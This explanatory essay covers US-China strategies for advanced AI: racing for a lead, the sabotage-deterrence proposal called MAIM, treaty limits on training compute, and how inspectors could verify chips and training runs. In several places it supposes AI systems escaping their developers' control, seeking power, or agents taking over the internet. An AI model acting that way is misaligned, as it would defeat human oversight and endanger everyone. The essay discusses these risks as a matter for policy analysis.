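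Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing needs to negotiate "night and day" before the summit to stop further chip controls, so AI safety will have to compete for attention. The G20 looks unlikely to agree on wider AI rules, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Any progress on the incident channel will probably have to come from the two governments' own talks.

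## Keeping a lead, deterring rivals or slowing down by agreement

An incident channel might stop an AI accident from starting a conflict, but it would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. Three larger strategies deal with the pace of development. A government can try to stay ahead of its rival, threaten to sabotage any project that might let the rival dominate everyone else, or agree with the rival that both will slow down. Each depends on different beliefs about the rival.

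| Strategy | What a government must believe about its rival | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | The rival can't catch up quickly, and will accept second place without attacking | The rival steals the technology, or starts a war to avoid defeat |
| Deterrence | The rival expects sabotage if it goes too far, and can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one | The rival goes ahead anyway, or attacks because of a false alarm |
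| Agreement | The rival would rather slow down together than race, and inspectors would catch it cheating in time | The rival builds superintelligence in secret while the other side waits |

### Staying ahead to buy time

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply of AI chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the other benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the isolated adversaries would give up competing in exchange for the same benefits. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a rival of equal power.

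Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*, with more emphasis on safety. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country a year ahead could spend six months on alignment, meaning work to make AI do what people intend, and still finish first, while a country only a month ahead could not. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept American safety rules in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

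The simplest formal models support part of this argument, because in them a larger lead lets the leader take more care. In practice, the leader also has to want to use its lead that way. Rendall and his co-authors observe that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner wrote before Trump returned to office, but his plan would have to work under whoever was president when the technology arrived.

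China's reaction is another weak point in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more harm than Americans could bear. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that phrases such as "eternal 1991" give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security, and Chinese officials could have that fear without misreading American intentions.

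The lead might also be too small or too easy to lose. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Keeping a rival 15 levels behind would be hard if it could steal the leader's models. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, and only level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap before a rival could use the stolen models. But the paper argues that such rapid change would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

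### Slowing down while keeping China behind

Amodei has since called for more caution without giving up the idea of a democratic lead. Semafor reports that in a January 2026 essay he argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. He predicted that if researchers did not slow down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

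The essay set out three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei wrote that global pacing would "require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

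From an American point of view, these requests are compatible, because American companies can slow down without being overtaken if China has too few chips to catch up. From a Chinese point of view, Beijing would be helping to preserve its own disadvantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to the necessary computing power. The United States could loosen chip controls in exchange for inspections. Amodei wanted to keep the controls, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

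### How Beijing and Washington replied

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", which would be in nobody's interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said all parties should work together on AI. He objected to how Amodei had described China, but neither accepted nor refused a common slowdown.

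The state newspaper Global Times had been harsher the day before. Its editorial granted that the essay appeared to be about global security but called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", full of measures to contain China. The timing was also bad, because a few days earlier American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, an accusation that China's commerce ministry called groundless.

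Beijing may still see danger in AI despite its objection to Amodei. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. China might be willing to discuss a slower pace if the proposal did not also guarantee it second place, but nobody has tested this with a formal offer.

Trump dismissed the call, and the White House did not require American companies to slow down. Two months later, in November, his administration tightened its controls on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei had asked for this measure, but the administration did not adopt the restraint that was supposed to accompany it. The rule probably had other causes, but a Chinese official who had read the Global Times editorial could easily have believed that containment had been the aim all along.

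### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM would work in stages:

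1. Each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects through spies, satellites and hacking.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the other country secretly interferes, for example by having an insider spoil a training run.
3. If that fails, it openly attacks the data centre's computers or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centre.

If each government expects this, neither has much to gain from starting such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already roughly in this position, because large data centres are easy to damage. They recommend making the stages clear to both sides and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

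The strategy is attractive to governments that distrust each other because neither has to believe the other's promises, and a country that is behind still has a way to protect itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want a race. They warn that officials who thought defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, and compare this choice to "global Russian roulette".

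However, a country can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and satellite photographs don't show what a data centre is training. *Against racing to AGI* describes how a government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training its most advanced system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival had started hiding its work. If the government then fired missiles at that site, it could start a nuclear war.

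The two governments would also need to know each other's red lines. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and neither country has published which step would lead it to attack. If the United States set its line at AI that could replace human AI researchers, and China set its line earlier, an American company could cross the Chinese line without anyone in Washington noticing. Publishing the lines would help, but it would also give each side a reason to build right up to the other's line.

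Secret sabotage may become harder as companies use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. That could remove the milder stages and leave only bombing, and a nuclear-armed country might not believe its rival would bomb it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think one might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, though by then an attack might come too late.

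Some of these problems would exist without MAIM. Katzke and Futerman argue that any race to superintelligence gives the losing side a reason to attack first, possibly in a limited way that it hopes will not provoke full retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors are trying to use that danger to deter states from starting the race. It is unclear whether a race or MAIM is more likely to end in war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say. They conclude that deterrence could only be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually allow developers to train dangerous systems without a large, vulnerable data centre. They also worry that each country would want AI systems built to fight the other's, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

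### Agreeing to slow down

Others proposed a voluntary pause well before Amodei did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July 2026.

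Roussel and colleagues describe a typical objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Shortly after the 2025 statement, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The think tank concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but it applies less to a ban that would also cover Alibaba. The think tank also treats one company's ambition as if it were the Chinese government's.

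Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon, have written a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main limits:

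- Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility.
- Members would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

People could keep using existing AI models, but the limit on training is a hundredth of the level at which the American FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate developers.

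A rough calculation shows why the draft covers such small groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training, so 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips would need about five years, so a country could ignore smaller groups without much risk. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, which are far easier to find.

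MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. An agreement with higher limits would be easier to accept and check, but it would let developers get closer to superintelligence before stopping them.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Verification would have to answer three questions. Where are the chips, what is in the data centres, and what are the chips doing?

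AI chips are much easier to track than software because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines needed to print them. Manufacturers could record the serial number of every new chip, and each later owner could report where it went. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

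A chip can also help prove where it is. A computer in a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software for its chips. A determined government might still extract a chip's secret key and use it to reply from somewhere else, so engineers would have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

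The older chips are a bigger problem because companies have sold millions without any such system. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 of these chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in about three days if they were all as powerful as H100s and in one place.

**Inspecting data centres.** Satellites can already find large sites from their construction, cooling equipment and power lines. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips would use about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Sixteen chips would use only about 22 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building.

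At declared sites, inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers, and install cameras and seals, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. They could check a random sample rather than everything. If a government secretly moved the chips out of 20 of a data centre's 1,000 racks, inspectors who opened 100 racks at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emptied racks. These methods mostly exist, but neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors in. They also would not reveal undeclared sites, so an agreement would still rely on spies and whistleblowers to find those.

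Checking what the chips are doing is the step that needs the most research. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one method. While a developer trains a model, the chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's current state. The developer later gives inspectors a full account of the training, and they repeat a few randomly chosen parts to see whether they get the same fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, the account is probably true, and the inspectors can use it to calculate how much computing the training used.

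The developer would be reluctant to show a rival's inspectors its data and methods. Both sides might trust a sealed computer that repeated the training and reported only whether the results matched, but they would first have to agree that neither had tampered with it. *Against racing to AGI* describes revealing as little as possible as a central research challenge.

A party could cheat by spreading a training run across sites that each stayed below the limit. It could also disguise training as ordinary use, because much modern training consists of having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, and those attempts look a lot like answering customers. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would make some large training runs impractical, but it could also interfere with legitimate work.

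Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing over time. If they halved the computing needed for the same result each year, then three years from now 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes eight times as many today. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this. It would also be the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop algorithms with very few chips, leaving inspectors little to detect. For much the same reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions would work in the long run.

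*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about verification. It argues that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. Those conditions might hold for a secret government project, but the argument is less convincing for today's leading developers, which use the same kinds of chips, and often the same data centres, to train frontier models and serve paying customers.

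### The case against racing

Critics of racing have arguments besides the hope of a verified treaty. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. If that is true, they argue, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as any enemy could, and rivals would have good reason to attack before it was finished. Even if the builders kept control, whoever commanded the system could overpower courts, elections and every other check at home. A country would have to avoid all three dangers to win.

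This argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive military advantage. It doesn't apply to those who want better AI for its economic benefits or for an ordinary military edge. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument by changing the payoffs of a game in four steps. Each payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for one country.

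| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so the dangers of a race are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Only the last row is an assurance game. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on the claim that cooperation would bring separate benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. The two philosophers say that only the order of the numbers matters, but a reader who doubts those benefits could accept everything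 else and still prefer to race.

Their argument about safety research is harder to avoid. Advocates of racing often say that researchers will solve alignment along the way. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails it. Racing that doubled the speed of development would also halve the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Laws and international agreements also take time, and faster AI research would not make legislatures deliberate much faster.

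Rendall and his co-authors add that the least careful competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This supports international rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough.

### What advocates of racing can answer

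The most serious reply is that an authoritarian victory might be permanent. Past dictatorships eventually fell to rebellions, wars or disputes among their leaders, but a government with superintelligence might be able to prevent all of these. Suppose someone considers permanent authoritarian rule half as bad as human extinction, and thinks racing would reduce its chance from 30 to 10 per cent. Racing would then be worthwhile if it raised the risk of extinction by less than 10 percentage points. People who reject these figures can still use the calculation to see where they disagree.

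Rendall and colleagues agree that fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but they note that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. This weakens the argument for racing but doesn't defeat it. An advocate could say that American courts, elections and a free press make dictatorship less likely than in China, and the argument only requires that difference to be large. The critics would answer that those protections might not survive if the president controlled a superintelligence.

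A second reply concerns cheating that nobody detects in time, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspections need to be more reliable when a cheat expects to gain more. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, a mutual race is worth 2, and winning alone is worth 5. If inspectors catch a secret project in time with probability d, and the other side responds by racing, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. A government would gain nothing by cheating if d were above one third. But if winning alone were worth 20, inspectors would have to catch cheating in time about 89 per cent of the time to remove the gain.

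Moderately good verification might therefore satisfy governments that see superintelligence as a valuable but limited advantage, though it might not satisfy a government that expects superintelligence to let it rule the world. Sanctions would help by increasing the penalty for being caught, but *Against racing to AGI* concedes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to deter a major power. The requirement to detect cheating in time is also demanding, because discovering a secret project a month after it has succeeded would be useless.

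Delay could also lead to deaths if advanced AI could cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented one death in twenty, a year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths, which is less than 0.04 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points. It is uncertain whether a delay would do this. Researchers may learn little about controlling advanced systems until they have some to study, and a pause that only one country observed might make things worse.

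Finally, a government might be convinced that its rival will race whatever it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether it should then race too. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to join in. In 2025 they also pointed out that talented researchers still moved between countries, developers still released many frontier models openly, and governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems. None of this would be likely in an all-out race between states. But this evidence covers only the situation so far, and a government that feared a sudden change in Beijing would want to know how much warning it would get.

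### Helping a rival to be careful

Rival states can share safety information even when they trust each other very little. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it wanted Soviet weapons under secure control despite the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues suggest treating alignment research in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A government could publish what it learned without a treaty or inspections, and doing so might also show that it did not want a race.

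The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the explosion any bigger. Governments would have to decide which discoveries mainly prevent accidents and which would also help a rival catch up. They could start by sharing tests for dangerous behaviour and ways to detect an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, which would give a rival little help in building a more powerful model.
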